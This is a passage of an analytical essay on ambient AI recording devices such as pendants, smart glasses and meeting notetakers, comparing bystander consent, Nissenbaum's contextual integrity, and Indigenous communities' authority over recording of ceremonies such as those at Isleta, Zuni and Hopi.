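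Meta bought Limitless in December 2025. In *Limitless has been acquired by Meta*, Siroker (2025) promised to support existing customers throughout 2026, which ends this month. Limitless stopped selling the pendant to new customers and ended the service in several markets, including the European Union, Britain, Brazil and South Korea, according to TechInformed's *Meta acquires Limitless, pendant users moved to free unlimited plan* (2025). Neither of Liou's two later pages mentions Consent Mode, and it is unclear whether the feature ever worked on a customer's pendant.

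### Bee's safeguards

Amazon's Bee devices have a button that turns the microphone on and off, and Rao adds that the Frontier has a light that shows when it is listening. This is an improvement on the earlier Bee. ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon acquires a wearable company whose product is always listening* reported that the earlier device glowed red when muted and showed no light when recording, so a bystander might have thought it was off while it was recording. Wearers can also set the Frontier to switch its microphone off after a period of silence, such as 10 or 15 minutes.

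Jeff Williams, a former Amazon security engineer, criticised these measures the day after the October launch in Bishop (2026), *Amazon's new Bee AI devices have a bystander problem*. He said the consent prompt and the light reach the wearer but not the people the device is recording. Amazon replied that the device has an automatic shutoff and reminders that tell users to ask permission.

The reminders don't address Williams's objection, since they too go to the wearer. The shutoff helps a little more, because a Bee left on a table in an empty room will have stopped listening by the time other people come in. But it depends on silence, when bystanders have least to lose. A drum, or a priest and a penitent talking quietly, would keep the microphone on.

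### Notetakers in meetings

Asking everyone should be easiest in a video meeting, which has a participant list and a start time. Older notetakers, such as Otter's and Fireflies', send a bot into the call, and its name in the participant list gives some notice. Newer ones, such as Granola, record audio from the user's own computer, so nothing appears in the list.

Sacra's *Why Meta bought Limitless*, an analysis for investors, judges that this invisible approach has begun to prevail. One of its attractions is that it reduces the awkwardness that Limitless couldn't avoid, because Limitless required its customers to ask. If Sacra is right, companies that make people ask will tend to lose business to companies that don't, which is a good reason to want a legal requirement of the kind Takhshid proposes. (Sacra isn't infallible. It also took Meta's purchase to signal the death of the AI pendant,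 and ten months later Amazon launched the Bee Frontier, which people can wear clipped to their clothes.)

Limitless, which also had a meeting recorder, warned users in *The importance of consent* that other participants would not know about the recording unless someone told them. It recommended asking aloud and also including the request in the calendar invitation, so that people could think about it beforehand. Asking in advance is better than having a bot appear after the meeting has begun, because by then anyone who objects has to interrupt colleagues or leave.

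The lawsuits partly concern who has to ask for consent. The plaintiffs suing Otter allege that it left its account holders to get everyone else's permission. In *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI*, filed in Illinois in December 2025, a woman alleges that the company's notetaker made a voiceprint of her without her written consent when someone else used it in a meeting she took part in. A voiceprint is a numerical description of a voice that lets software recognise the speaker again. Both complaints rest on the idea that a host can't consent for the guests.

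### Guests at home, and a survey in China

The same problem comes up when the couple in Sacramento have a friend to dinner. Their agreement with each other doesn't cover the friend, who may not recognise a pendant as a recording device and has even less reason to suspect the television. A host can easily ask at the door, but refusing is harder for a guest because it means asking the hosts to change how they live in their own home.

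In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation by surveying 232 people in China who wore camera glasses or might do so, and 293 who answered as bystanders. Each participant read six scenarios: a travel video on a street with companions, shopping among strangers in a mall, a meeting with colleagues, a hospital consultation with strangers nearby, a private party with friends, and a workout in a gym among strangers. They answered mostly on seven-point scales. Across the six scenarios, concern averaged 5.07 among bystanders and 4.59 among wearers. The difference was largest at the private party, at 0.79 points. Friends may trust one another, but the wearer apparently overestimates how far that trust extends to the camera.

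On average, wearers rated recording as more reasonable than not in every scenario, though their ratings ranged from 5.92 on the street to a barely reasonable 4.17 in the gym. Wang and colleagues describe the wearers' view as relatively stable, but a difference of 1.75 points suggests that it depended a good deal on the setting. Most bystanders said they would respond to being filmed, usually by avoiding the camera. Depending on the scenario, 26% to 51% said they would ask the wearer to stop.

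Bystanders expected more prior consent than wearers were willing to give, and the difference was statistically significant (p < .01). In the gym, the gap was 0.81 points on a seven-point scale. The only other protection or piece of information with a significant overall gap was control over sharing, where the gap in the gym was 1.04 points. Wang and colleagues write of a "persistent chasm", which is too strong for differences of about one point, but the two groups do disagree most about the measures that would let a bystander say no.

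Only 41.3% of bystanders and 35.3% of wearers thought the recording light was sufficient. Objections included that it was too small, hard to see in bright surroundings, easy to cover, and meaningless to people who hadn't learned what it was for. When asked what should be added, 71.7% of bystanders and 58.6% of wearers chose a sound. Slightly more wearers (59.7%) chose telling people themselves, but only 34.5% of bystanders chose that, perhaps because they doubted that wearers would remember.

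For the second part of the study, Wang and colleagues formed ten pairs, each with a human-computer interaction researcher or designer and a user of camera glasses. Each person rated twelve protections from one to seven on several measures, then discussed them with their partner. Where the table shows two scores together, the first is from the researchers and designers.

| Kind of protection | What the pairs considered | Ratings |
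|---|---|---|
| Signals from the glasses | Ring of lights; shutter sounds and spoken announcements; outward-facing display; message to nearby phones | Light ring 3.9 and 5.7 for effectiveness; phone message 5.05 overall for protection but 3.45 for social acceptability |
| Choices by the bystander | Hand gesture; worn marker; app that broadcasts a preference; permission request to the bystander's phone | Permission request 5.6 and 5.8 for protection, but only 2.6 from users for convenience |
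| Automatic protection | Blurring of faces; geofence that stops recording in sensitive places | Blurring 5.6 and 5.4 for protection; geofence 6.8 and 6.0 |
| Tracing afterwards | Watermark that identifies the device; alert when a person's face appears in an upload | Moderate, from 3.9 to 5.4 |

The permission request is the most direct way to ask everyone, but the users found it close to unusable. One said that at a tourist site he might have to negotiate with a hundred people and would miss the moment he wanted to film. For public spaces, 80% of participants chose the light ring and no user chose gestures. Several participants disliked gestures and markers because these make the person at risk do the work. One user, told about messages that would alert people nearby, asked, "What's the point of awareness? I know, but can I stop it?"

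The geofence, the highest-rated protection, doesn't ask anyone for consent. In places such as changing rooms, 60–70% of participants chose it, and one wanted it to shut off recording no matter who was filming. Although the participants had come to discuss consent, most preferred a fixed rule where they felt most exposed.

These findings have limits. The second part had twenty participants, and all the researchers in it were under thirty. In the survey, fewer than a quarter of the "wearers" had ever owned or used such glasses, and the bystanders came from university mailing lists. Everyone reported what they thought they would want or do. Most importantly for restricted settings, none of the scenarios involved a sacred place or ceremony. The gym and the hospital are sensitive because people there are undressed, unwell or exerting themselves, whereas a Pueblo dancer is in full view of a crowd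 and may not feel exposed. The study also concerned cameras, so it offers little evidence about a watch that only listens.

### Recognising a voice in order to ignore it

Even with better default settings, Consent Mode would have required the device to analyse a stranger's voice before getting consent, and to keep listening to hear whether the stranger agreed. Software can identify a voice as new only by comparing it with stored voices, and Rewind's plan, as Takhshid describes it, relied on voice fingerprints and on software that works out who said what.

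Listening for people's consent may itself break the law. Weinstein, writing about Apple's watch on the Privacy Forum mailing list, points out that states requiring everyone's consent usually restrict eavesdropping as well as recording. Illinois also requires a company to get a written release before it collects a voiceprint, so a spoken yes would come too late and would not be in writing.

Refusals are also a problem, because the device must either keep the person's voiceprint, which is biometric data they didn't want it to have, or delete it and ask them again at every meeting. The device shouldn't accept a child's consent at all, and Takhshid notes that to recognize a child it would need either to judge age from the voice or to trust the wearer.

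Voice recognition also makes mistakes. The Sacramento couple told Marketplace that their pendants often mistook one of them for the other, even though the devices hear them both every evening. This mistake does little harm in a transcript, but in Consent Mode the device would record one person based on another's consent.

Even perfect voice recognition would not be enough, because people agree to be recorded in particular conversations. A priest might let a parishioner's pendant record their chat over coffee on Sunday. If the pendant stored his agreement along with his voiceprint, it would recognise him in the confessional the following Saturday and record his conversation there too.

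### Rules that nobody present can waive

The main objection to relying on consent is that some rules forbid recording even when everyone recorded agrees to it. Even perfect technology would not remove this objection. The Church forbids recording a confession even if both the priest and the penitent agree, and the Pueblo's order at Isleta forbids a visitor from filming a dancer even if he tells her she is welcome to.

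Consent excuses an act only when it comes from the person whose claim the act would violate. For example, a man can't give a friend permission to read his sister's diary. A penitent can give up his own privacy, but the ban also protects the sacrament, which isn't his to give up. The Pueblo's order concerns harm to its traditions and customs, so a dancer can waive his own objection to appearing in a video but not the Pueblo's objection to the video existing. Even if every dancer agrees, they can't waive that objection on behalf of the Governor and the Tribal Council. Similarly, a witness who is happy to be filmed can't authorise filming in a courtroom that bars cameras.

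A consent feature could even make matters worse in these settings. If the device asks both people and both agree, recording appears to be allowed, so the penitent has less reason to think of the Church's rule than if the device had never asked.

Supporters of consent could answer that the device, or its maker, should ask the Pueblo as well. That would solve the problem, but it gives up the idea that the decision belongs to the people within range, because their agreement would count only after the community had agreed.

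### Consent as a minimum

The better reply is that a device can require the agreement of the people present and also obey the rule of the place. Consent was never supposed to be sufficient, but most places have no collective rule about recording, and there the bystanders' agreement may be the only protection they have. Neither the Church's law nor the Pueblo's would have helped the customers in Cox's café.

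Asking is also a good way to find out that a rule exists. A visitor who asks a dancer for permission to record will very likely hear that the Pueblo doesn't allow it, and a penitent who asks the priest will learn about the Church's ban. Asking requires no map or sensor, and it helps honest people who missed the sign. But it works only if they ask before the device starts, and an ambient assistant may already have been running for hours.

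Even as a minimum requirement, consent needs exceptions. If everyone in range could veto a recording, a police officer misusing his powers could too. A deaf wearer who needs live captions shouldn't have to switch them off because someone at the table objects, at least if the device saves nothing.

With those exceptions, an assistant could treat a refusal as a reason to stop without treating agreement as permission to record. A bystander who agreed would be withdrawing only their own objection, and any local rule against recording would still apply. In the confessional, the assistant would have to stop even if both people agreed, and it would need something other than their answers to tell it where it was.

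## The case for following the norms of the setting

Some privacy scholars believe that technology should follow the privacy norms of the setting it is used in. People already follow such norms in hospitals, classrooms and friends' kitchens, mostly without thinking about them. A priest and a penitent, for example, don't negotiate over whether their conversation is confidential, because both know that confessions are. In these scholars' view, an ambient assistant should follow the setting's norms as a considerate guest would, whatever its wearer prefers and whether or not everyone present has consented.

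People who argue for following the norms of the setting draw on a theory called contextual integrity. The philosopher Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, used it to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public, which is hard to condemn if privacy means secrecy. She took from the political philosopher Michael Walzer the idea that social life consists of separate spheres with their own standards. On her theory, both gathering information and passing it on must suit the sphere in which they happen. Nissenbaum (2010), in *Privacy in Context*, describes privacy as a right to live in a world where information about us mostly travels as we expect, rather than a right to control personal information or keep it from others.

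### Five parameters and a two-step test

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow of personal information by five parameters:

- the *sender*, who passes the information on
- the *recipient*, who gets it
- the *subject*, whom it is about
- the *type* of information, such as a diagnosis or a salary
- the *transmission principle*, the condition under which it passes, such as in confidence, for money, under a warrant or with consent

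The norms of a setting determine all five parameters of an information flow, and a flow that departs from them breaches privacy. People's roles matter, such as whether the recipient is a doctor. In Cox's café, the customers had little legal protection because anyone nearby could overhear them. Nissenbaum answers this kind of argument with the example of a shopping cart. Ten people each glancing into it on different days is not the same as one party recording its contents. In the café, the watch was a new recipient, and because of it the customers could no longer rely on seeing who was listening.

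Consent is only one of many transmission principles here, and it need not come from the subject. A parent or a judge may have to give it. The Pueblo's rule therefore fits the scheme, since images of a ceremony may pass only if the Pueblo's authorities allow it, whatever a dancer says. Nissenbaum also doubts that consent helps much when the technology is complicated. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) points out that people won't read a notice long enough to be accurate, while a short one leaves out the details that matter. The short request that Limitless suggested, for example, left out the training of AI models. In Voices of VR's *Primer on the Contextual Integrity Theory of Privacy with Philosopher Helen Nissenbaum* (2021), she objects that consent puts the whole decision on "the least capable person", the one whose data it is.

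Nissenbaum's nine-step procedure for judging a new practice comes down to two steps. First, the evaluator compares the new flow of information with the established norm. If any parameter has changed in a way the norm doesn't allow, the flow is a *prima facie* violation, meaning it counts as wrong until someone shows otherwise. Second, the evaluator asks whether the new flow is still better, by weighing the interests of the people affected, general values such as fairness and freedom, and the purposes of the setting. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy* (Nissenbaum, 2013), a set of lecture slides, gives a strict version in which a disruptive flow must pass on all three counts.

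Other theories of privacy also weigh interests and values, but few make the purposes of the setting so central. Confidentiality serves the aims of medicine, for example, because patients who fear a leak may lie to their doctors, switch doctors or avoid care, which harms other people's health as well as their own. The same reasoning sometimes justifies an exception to a patient's confidentiality. Doctors must report certain diseases to public health officials, and Nissenbaum accepts this because it serves the aims of medicine.

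### A confession, with and without an assistant

Suppose a penitent forgets to switch off an assistant that transcribes what it hears and uploads the text.

| Parameter | Confession without a device | Confession with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The penitent | The penitent, and then the device, which passes on what both people say |
| Recipient | The priest | The priest, the assistant and its maker; later, anyone who can open the notes |
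| Subject | The penitent and anyone he mentions | The same people, and the priest, whose advice is now on file |
| Type of information | Sins and their circumstances | The same in text, with the time, the place and whatever the software infers |
| Transmission principle | Absolute secrecy on the priest's side | The company's terms and the user's settings |

Adding new recipients is enough to fail the first step. A confession involves only a penitent and a confessor, and the assistant and its maker are neither. The maker may promise, as Apple does for Siri Recap, that its servers keep nothing. That promise limits what the company can do with the confession, so it belongs in the second step, but the company has still received the confession. The transmission principle also changes, though less visibly, because a company can change its terms while the seal of confession allows no exceptions.

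Recording a confession is worse if the priest is the one wearing the watch. Nissenbaum uses a priest who divulges a confession to a third party as a standard example of a violation, and here a third party would get the confession through the priest's own watch.

In the second step, the penitent's interest in rereading good advice counts in the assistant's favour. But people who suspect their words may reach a server will hold back or stay away, just as patients do, and a confession that leaves out the worst sin has failed. Recording is also unfair to the priest, because the seal prevents him from publicly correcting a summary that garbles his advice. The presumption therefore stands, and the penitent can write down the advice after leaving.

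The result may be different for a deaf penitent whose glasses show captions of the priest's words, provided that the glasses process the speech on the device and erase each line after displaying it. Nobody outside the confessional receives anything, and the captions help the confession take place. Contextual integrity would probably allow this, though a flat rule against switching on any device would forbid it.

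An assistant that declines to transcribe a confession may still be able to infer what was said from other information. Nissenbaum retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison in which a priest remarks at a party that the first person who ever confessed to him admitted a murder. Another guest then greets the priest and reveals that he was that first penitent. Only someone who hears both remarks learns that this guest confessed to murder. An assistant that listens all day is well placed to combine remarks like these. It might leave the confession unrecorded and still guess the sin from a tearful phone call beforehand and a search for divorce lawyers afterwards. Nissenbaum argues that being able to infer a fact doesn't give anyone a right to it, and that the inferred fact is subject to its own norms. An assistant that followed her view would neither record a confession nor try to guess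 what was said.

### A support group

A support group for people who drink too much has looser norms. One member speaks to the others, often about his family as well as himself. The information he shares includes the fact that he came. The group promises anonymity, so members use first names and keep what they hear to themselves. The sharing is also mutual, since people who listen one week may speak the next.

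An assistant worn by one member of an anonymous group adds two listeners, itself and its maker, just as it would in the confessional. It can also destroy the group's anonymity without recording what anyone says, because a log of the time, the place and the voices it recognised shows who attended. The exchange also stops being reciprocal when one member goes home with a record of the others. The group's purpose is a strong reason against all this, because newcomers come on the understanding that nobody will find out.

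But a member may tell his own story to anyone he likes, so an assistant that kept only the wearer's words, with no trace of where he said them, would do much less harm. The members could also agree to record a talk for someone who is ill, an exception of a kind that a priest and a penitent can't make.

### Whether custom deserves the benefit of the doubt

Some established norms are bad, and a theory that starts by favouring them may protect the wrong people. Nissenbaum acknowledges this on one of her slides, writing, "This is a terribly conservative theory!" She argues that an established norm usually reflects a compromise among many interests, and that the second step can expose the norms that don't. A police force's custom of keeping cameras away from arrests would be hard to justify at that step, because answering to the public is part of the purpose of policing.

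van de Poel (2022), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, was not satisfied. A technology can deepen an existing injustice without breaking any norm, in which case the first step finds nothing wrong. The philosopher O'Neill, who has extended contextual integrity beyond privacy, replied in 2023. She grants the point, and lets the evaluator appeal to ethical principles from outside the theory. She also makes the presumption a matter of degree. It is stronger for an old norm than for a recent one, stronger when we understand poorly what the norm does, and weaker when the world around it has changed a great deal. On this scale, the secrecy of confession and the Pueblo's control of its ceremonies earn a strong presumption, because both are old and outsiders tend to understand them badly.

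Custom can also shift in the companies' favour. *Why you should not use CI to evaluate socially disruptive technology* (Prégent, 2025) describes an objection from the legal scholar Lisa Austin, who worried that once a society has grown used to surveillance, it no longer counts as a loss of privacy under the theory. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), the law professor Diamantis expects courts to make this worse, because when a company wins a case, its practice continues and becomes part of the existing practice that judges compare the next case with.

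This is a serious problem for the café. If enough people wear these devices for long enough, customers will come to expect their conversations to be recorded. An evaluator could still object on grounds of purpose, but the presumption would then favor recording. The two test cases are less vulnerable, because a published order or canon stays in force even if visitors forget that their watches are recording.

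### A member, a tourist and a guest at one dance

Nissenbaum warns against treating contexts as places. Roles, activities and purposes make up a context, and a church or a plaza can hold several contexts at once. At a dance in Isleta, a member of the Pueblo is taking part in its religious life. A tourist beside her is on holiday, where people photograph whatever they like. A guest of the Pueblo member's family has a duty to do as his hosts do. All three contexts are present at the same dance, but their norms conflict.

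Diamantis thinks this looseness will favour whoever can pay for the better argument. Nissenbaum compares searching the web to using a library, and concludes that search records deserve strict confidentiality. Google could reply that the people searching are its customers, or the audience it sells to advertisers, and nothing in the theory rules out those descriptions. Diamantis also complains that critics have received little response. Among papers by Nissenbaum and her regular co-authors, he found six that cited the main criticisms and one that acknowledged what the criticism was.

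His worry is about judges, but it applies more strongly to an ambient assistant. The assistant's maker writes the software that determines what setting the device is in, so the company he fears as a litigant would also act as the judge.

O'Neill's partial answer is that contexts nest inside one another, so when two of them blur, the evaluator can ask whether the shared ends of the larger one suffer. This works quite well at Isleta. The tourist's outing depends on the ceremony, but the ceremony would go on without the tourist, so the ceremony's norm should prevail. The Pueblo's order removes any remaining doubt because it binds members and non-members alike. At a festival or street procession with no written rule, someone would have to judge which norm should prevail, and two fair-minded people might well disagree.

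### Communities that object to capture itself

The theory also fits Isleta less well where no personal information is transferred. Nissenbaum (2007) offered it as an account of such transfers and did not claim that it defined privacy completely. The Pueblo's ban covers even a sketch that shows nobody recognisable and never leaves the visitor's notebook. Such a sketch has no subject and no recipient, so an evaluator has nothing to examine under the five parameters.

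Capture could itself be counted as a flow of information. Nissenbaum's 2004 article covers gathering information as well as spreading it, and a photograph moves information from a dancer to the device and the person wearing it. This approach covers a portrait, but not a drum recording or a sketch.

O'Neill's broader version handles this case better. She treats a context as sound to the extent that its practices and norms serve the shared ends of the people in it, and those norms need not concern information. On her account, a device that takes a likeness of the dance breaks a norm of the ceremony, whether or not anybody's privacy suffers. But the parameters then contribute little to the evaluation. An evaluator has to rely on the Pueblo's own account to know what the ceremony is for and what would damage it.

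Nissenbaum raises a related difficulty with her own theory, which is that its norms don't apply to raw signals taken alone. She calls these signals "data primitives", and they include the electrical pulse of a mouse click, a pair of map coordinates, and a pattern of pixels. Norms apply to things that mean something to people, such as a diagnosis or a confession, and a pulse means nothing until someone interprets it. The maker of an always-on device could therefore argue that sound in a sealed buffer isn't a flow of information, because no one has yet turned it into words. Nissenbaum replies that rival theories only postpone the problem, because they too must eventually explain which data deserve protection and why. Her reply is fair, but a community that bans recording outright doesn't have the problem, because its rule never depended on what the recording meant.

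### Norms that nobody has settled yet

Wang and colleagues observe that for glasses that capture constantly, the transmission principles "remain undefined". The host of Voices of VR has a similar worry about headsets, which mix medical-grade sensing with consumer entertainment. According to Scientific American's *AI's next battleground is your body* (2026), New Yorkers scrawled "surveillance tool" across subway advertisements for the Friend pendant. The magazine connects such resistance with Nissenbaum's remark that information flows provoke protest when they break entrenched norms. The graffiti suggests that the pendant violates some norm, but it gives little indication of what a better pendant would do.

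Nissenbaum recommends looking for a familiar activity with the same purpose and borrowing its norms, as she does with the library. If there isn't one, the evaluator should derive a norm from the purposes and values at stake.

Prégent argues that borrowing norms from another context is illegitimate. By Nissenbaum's own account, a norm has authority because it developed in a particular context, so it can't simply move to another. The choice of comparison also decides the result. If Nissenbaum had compared the web to newspapers or broadcasting, she would have found a norm of open access, and the search companies' tracking would have passed the first step without reaching the second. Apple's comparison of a recap to notes jotted down after a conversation shows how this can happen. Siri Recap changes very little if those notes are the right precedent, but almost everything if the right precedent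 is a hidden stenographer.

Nissenbaum had already removed part of this difficulty in her 2019 article, where she decided that an evaluation can begin without a precedent. The evaluator can map the flow of information and go straight to interests, values and purposes, so a flattering comparison no longer exempts a product from the harder questions. This doesn't answer Prégent's other objection, that people will interpret a setting's values according to their politics. Prégent concludes that contextual integrity can judge a socially disruptive technology only after new norms have formed.

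This may well be right about cafés and dinner tables, but it has much less force in restricted settings, where a new device enters an established setting. Prégent herself sees no problem in judging a virtual assistant in a doctor's surgery by medicine's existing norms, and the same should hold for a watch in a confessional. The theory is therefore most dependable where a community has an old and definite rule, and least dependable in the ordinary places where people spend most of their day.

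### What a machine would need to know

An assistant that followed contextual integrity would have to know what setting it was in, what roles the people around it had, and which norm governed the flow of information. Learning these facts is harder than checking the flow against the norm. Nissenbaum and three computer scientists showed in 2006 that a formal logic could express privacy norms, including parts of American health privacy law.

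Some settings give a device more guidance than others. Nissenbaum names courtrooms and church services among those whose norms are spelled out in great detail, whereas people at a party rely largely on tact. Roles are harder to detect, because a priest may hear a confession and then, half an hour later, talk as a friend in the same chair. To identify the type of information, the device would have to understand what people were saying, so it would have to listen to a confession it shouldn't hear before it could recognize it as one.

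Nissenbaum generally insists on all five parameters, but lets a designer leave out some that the setting already fixes. A confession allows no outside recipient for any of its contents, so the assistant doesn't need to classify what is said. It only needs to recognise that a confession is beginning, because it can always know that it is an outsider. In a hospital it would need much finer judgement, because a symptom that should reach the doctor should not reach an advertiser.

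Researchers have tested language models on judgements of this kind and have used the theory to develop training methods. But at Isleta, even a model that recognised the dance would have to get the rule from the Pueblo.

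## The case for letting the community decide

Even when an assistant knows the Pueblo's rule, contextual integrity lets someone weigh that rule against the interests of tourists, families and researchers. People who would let the community decide object to this weighing because they believe the authority to permit recording belongs to the community whose ceremony it is, and that the community doesn't owe anyone a reason for refusing.

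In Arizona, the Hopi Cultural Preservation Office's *Protocol for Research, Publication and Recordings* requires anyone planning a recording project to submit a proposal covering its benefits to the Hopi, its risks and how it will obtain consent. The Tribe may still deny a permit, and the protocol doesn't require it to explain why. The Pueblo of Isleta likewise bases its order on its inherent power to govern itself. Householders have a similar and widely accepted power over photographers who come to the door.

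### What outsiders took

In 1879 the US government's Bureau of Ethnology, a research office, sent its first expedition to Zuni, a Pueblo in western New Mexico. Many people there were happy to pose for the expedition's photographer, but he met resistance when he tried to photograph religious ceremonies. *Photography as Social and Economic Exchange* (Holman, 1996) quotes Matilda Coxe Stevenson, a member of the expedition, who explained that people so disliked having their masks and rituals "carried away on paper" that the party took few photographs, and that she sketched the altars and masks without their knowledge. *From Six Directions*, Belarde-Lewis's (2013) dissertation on how her own Pueblo of Zuni protects its knowledge, quotes a 1906 letter in which Stevenson complained that her official camera was too large to slip up her sleeve.

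This makes Isleta's ban on sketching seem less surprising, because sketching at Zuni was a way around people's objection to the camera. Stevenson wanted to use a camera, and some glasses now have one built in.

Visitors took thousands of photographs at Zuni between 1875 and 1925. In 1923 a museum expedition tried to film Shalako, a winter ceremony. Opponents in the Pueblo stopped the filming, and Zuni has banned photography of its religious ceremonies ever since. The Hopi banned it in the same decade, according to Qua' Toqti's *Photography in early days posed no problems* (1974). Despite that title, early photography did cause problems. *W.H. Boorne's Photos of the Medicine Lodge Ceremony* describes pictures that George Wharton James took, probably without permission, inside kivas, the Pueblos' ceremonial rooms, at the Hopi village of Mishongnovi. They show an altar and the loose snakes used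 in the Snake Dance. After camera phones appeared, the village closed that dance to non-Indians for at least a year, partly because visitors kept recording it.

Sound recordings have caused similar trouble. In *Who Owns Our Ancestors' Voices?*, Reed (2016) describes what he calls a familiar story, in which a researcher records ceremonial songs on a reservation and members of the tribe find them years later on sale or streaming. Reed, who is Hopi, led a project to return songs that the collector Laura Boulton recorded in the 1930s and 1940s. Columbia University bought her collection in 1964 and has returned more than 100 songs to Hopi descendants, according to the university's *Rare Indigenous Music Recordings Go Home Again*.

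The law gave tribes little help. When Reed wrote, federal copyright did not cover recordings made before 15 February 1972. State law filled that gap elsewhere, but it generally doesn't govern property on tribal land. A singer who performed for Boulton in 1940 could not have agreed to streaming, because it didn't exist. The Hopi protocol is meant to prevent this problem by covering devices "discovered or yet to be discovered".

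Holman, the first director of Zuni's museum, warns against treating this history as one of helpless victims. He found no evidence that anyone coerced Zuni people into allowing photography of their religion, and he rejects the old story that Indians feared the camera. Many bargained with photographers. In the 1920s one woman told a visitor to take her picture, then held on to his companion's hand until she got a quarter.

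His account strengthens the community's claim. If the right to refuse depended on past injury, a company with a clean record could ask for an exemption. But if Zuni people understood photography, traded in it for decades and then decided to keep it out of their ceremonies, that decision was theirs to make.

### Knowledge meant for some people

Some communities refuse recording to limit who learns what a ceremony contains. Holman explains that certain people at Zuni hold religious knowledge on the community's behalf, and others should not have it. Belarde-Lewis describes medicine and kiva societies that have their own knowledge, so a Zuni who has not joined one may have no more right to its secrets than a tourist. She also describes how the Makah, in Washington State, cut and shuffle the songs in their own documentaries so nobody can learn them without the proper spiritual training. At Uluru,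 a sandstone rock in central Australia, some features are like sacred scripture to the Anangu, its traditional owners. Parks Australia explains that only specific people should see these features, and only in their original place.

This helps explain why a Pueblo would forbid its own members to record. A member's assistant could reveal knowledge to others in the community who are not supposed to have it, for instance if a summary of a ceremony reached a relative who had not been initiated.

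The best argument for not demanding reasons is that a religious leader might have to reveal what a song is for to explain fully why outsiders must not hear it. Leaders can sometimes give a partial explanation. Between 1970 and 1992, Zuni recovered 69 carved images of its war gods, the Ahayu:da, from museums and collectors. Its leaders explained why the figures mattered without disclosing anything that only initiated people may know. Holders returned 26 of them before 1990, when Congress passed the law that lets tribes claim sacred objects from federally funded museums. Those holders gave up valuable objects because of a religious claim they couldn't fully examine. A Pueblo would be asking less of a company by asking that its watches not record there.

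### The CARE Principles

These refusals are part of a wider claim, called Indigenous data sovereignty, that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data about themselves, their lands and their cultures. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba et al., 2020) bases this claim on the 2007 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which affirms those peoples' right to self-determination. It also draws on principles for the ownership, control, access and possession of data that First Nations in Canada developed in the 1990s. Its definition of Indigenous data includes oral histories, clan knowledge and cultural sites as well as census and health records, no matter who collects them, so it would cover a tourist's AI summary of a Pueblo dance.

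The CARE Principles are Collective benefit, Authority to control, Responsibility and Ethics. Participants at a workshop in Botswana drafted them in November 2018 to complement the FAIR principles of 2016, which call for scientific data to be Findable, Accessible, Interoperable and Reusable. FAIR describes qualities of the data, whereas CARE concerns the people behind it and the purposes it serves. An archive of ceremonial songs recorded in secret could score well on FAIR if someone had catalogued it properly and stored it in a standard format. Carroll and colleagues want data stewards to follow both sets, which should be easy for a rainfall record but is harder for a sacred song, because being easy to find is a large part of the harm.

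Carroll and colleagues were writing about research, government and museum data, but each principle has consequences for an ambient assistant.

*Collective benefit* means that Indigenous peoples should gain from data about them, for example by using it to govern or reusing it for their own purposes. A visitor's summary of a dance helps the visitor and perhaps the company, but not the Pueblo. An assistant that helped an elder record stories for the tribe's own language archive would serve this principle better. That benefit alone wouldn't be enough, because Carroll and colleagues require data governance to address all four principles.

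*Authority to control* means that Indigenous peoples set the rules for their data and take an active part in decisions about data that others hold. The Pueblo would set the rule for an assistant, and the maker would have to ensure that the assistant followed it. The Pueblo would also need a way to get at material that had already left its land. Isleta's order is aimed at individuals, so if a company keeps transcripts on its servers, the Pueblo would have to deal with the company as well. It would need to know that a transcript exists before it could demand it.

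*Responsibility* concerns the relationship between people who work with data and the community it comes from, and includes investing in the community's own capacity. No small Pueblo can study every update from Apple, Meta and Amazon, so a maker that took this principle seriously would consult communities before a release and pay for their time. Zuni's museum did something comparable when it received three thousand photographic prints from a Smithsonian archive, more than a thousand of them showing religious ceremonies. It asked religious leaders to pick out the prints to restrict, and the leaders took charge of those and documented each one in the Zuni language.

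*Ethics* means that Indigenous peoples judge the benefits, harms and future uses of data by their own values. A company therefore can't decide on its own that a summary is harmless because it contains no audio. Visitors to Hopi villages may not even take notes, so the Hopi have in effect already ruled out such summaries.

### Labels and a technical standard

Local Contexts, an organisation that works on Indigenous data, supplies labels and notices for digital collections. Communities use the labels to state their conditions for an item, and museums and libraries use the notices to flag that such conditions may exist. Carroll and colleagues describe plans for special CARE notices in the Smithsonian's catalogues. A 2019 Smithsonian directive had already created a restriction code for sensitive content, including material that requires "an appropriate level of knowledge to view and understand".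 The directive acknowledges that communities define sensitive content differently.

Engineers now have a standard too. On 14 November 2025, IEEE, an association of technical professionals, published a recommended practice on the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data, number 2890-2025, more than five years after authorising the project (IEEE, 2025). It provides common parameters for recording where data came from and which peoples have a connection with it. It covers future datasets as well as historical collections, according to the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *IEEE Provenance*. Carroll led the work, according to the University of Arizona's *U of A expert leads process to codify the first global standard*, and Local Contexts offers the standard as a free download in *First global standard on Indigenous Peoples' data*. As a recommended practice, it doesn't oblige anyone to comply.

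Labels and provenance records describe files that already exist. If a pair of glasses photographed a dance at Isleta and attached a perfect provenance record to the image, the record would mainly document the offence. A company preparing training data might later use such records to find and remove the images. But the record would have to stay attached through every stage of processing, and a wearer who pasted a summary into an email would probably not include it.

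### Refusing to let the data exist

Authority to control, one of the four principles, probably includes the power to refuse to let any data be created. Carroll and colleagues list collection among the activities that Indigenous peoples should control, along with storage, analysis, use and reuse, and a people that controls collection can presumably decline it. This isn't obvious, though, because much of their argument is about making better use of data, and they conclude that the principles will increase its value for reuse. The other three principles mostly matter once a community has agreed to data collection.

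Belarde-Lewis found the same gap in a proposal to protect traditional knowledge with licences modelled on software licences. She objects that a licence suits a group ready to share on certain terms but offers no recourse to a group trying to prevent disclosure. Labels have the same limitation.

The Hopi protocol fits a refusal better because it applies before anyone records, and it counts maps and hand drawings among recording devices. The Zuni have a simpler method, which is to leave things out. Their Map Art Project is a series of paintings of places in Zuni history. Its advisers deliberately omitted sites where people still worship, so there are no paintings of those sites to restrict.

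### Google and the summit of Uluru

At least one large technology company, Google, has complied with a community's wishes about images of a sacred place. The Anangu had been asking visitors not to climb Uluru since at least 1985, and the climb closed on 26 October 2019. For almost eleven months afterwards, people could still view the climb on Google Street View through 360-degree photographs that users had uploaded.

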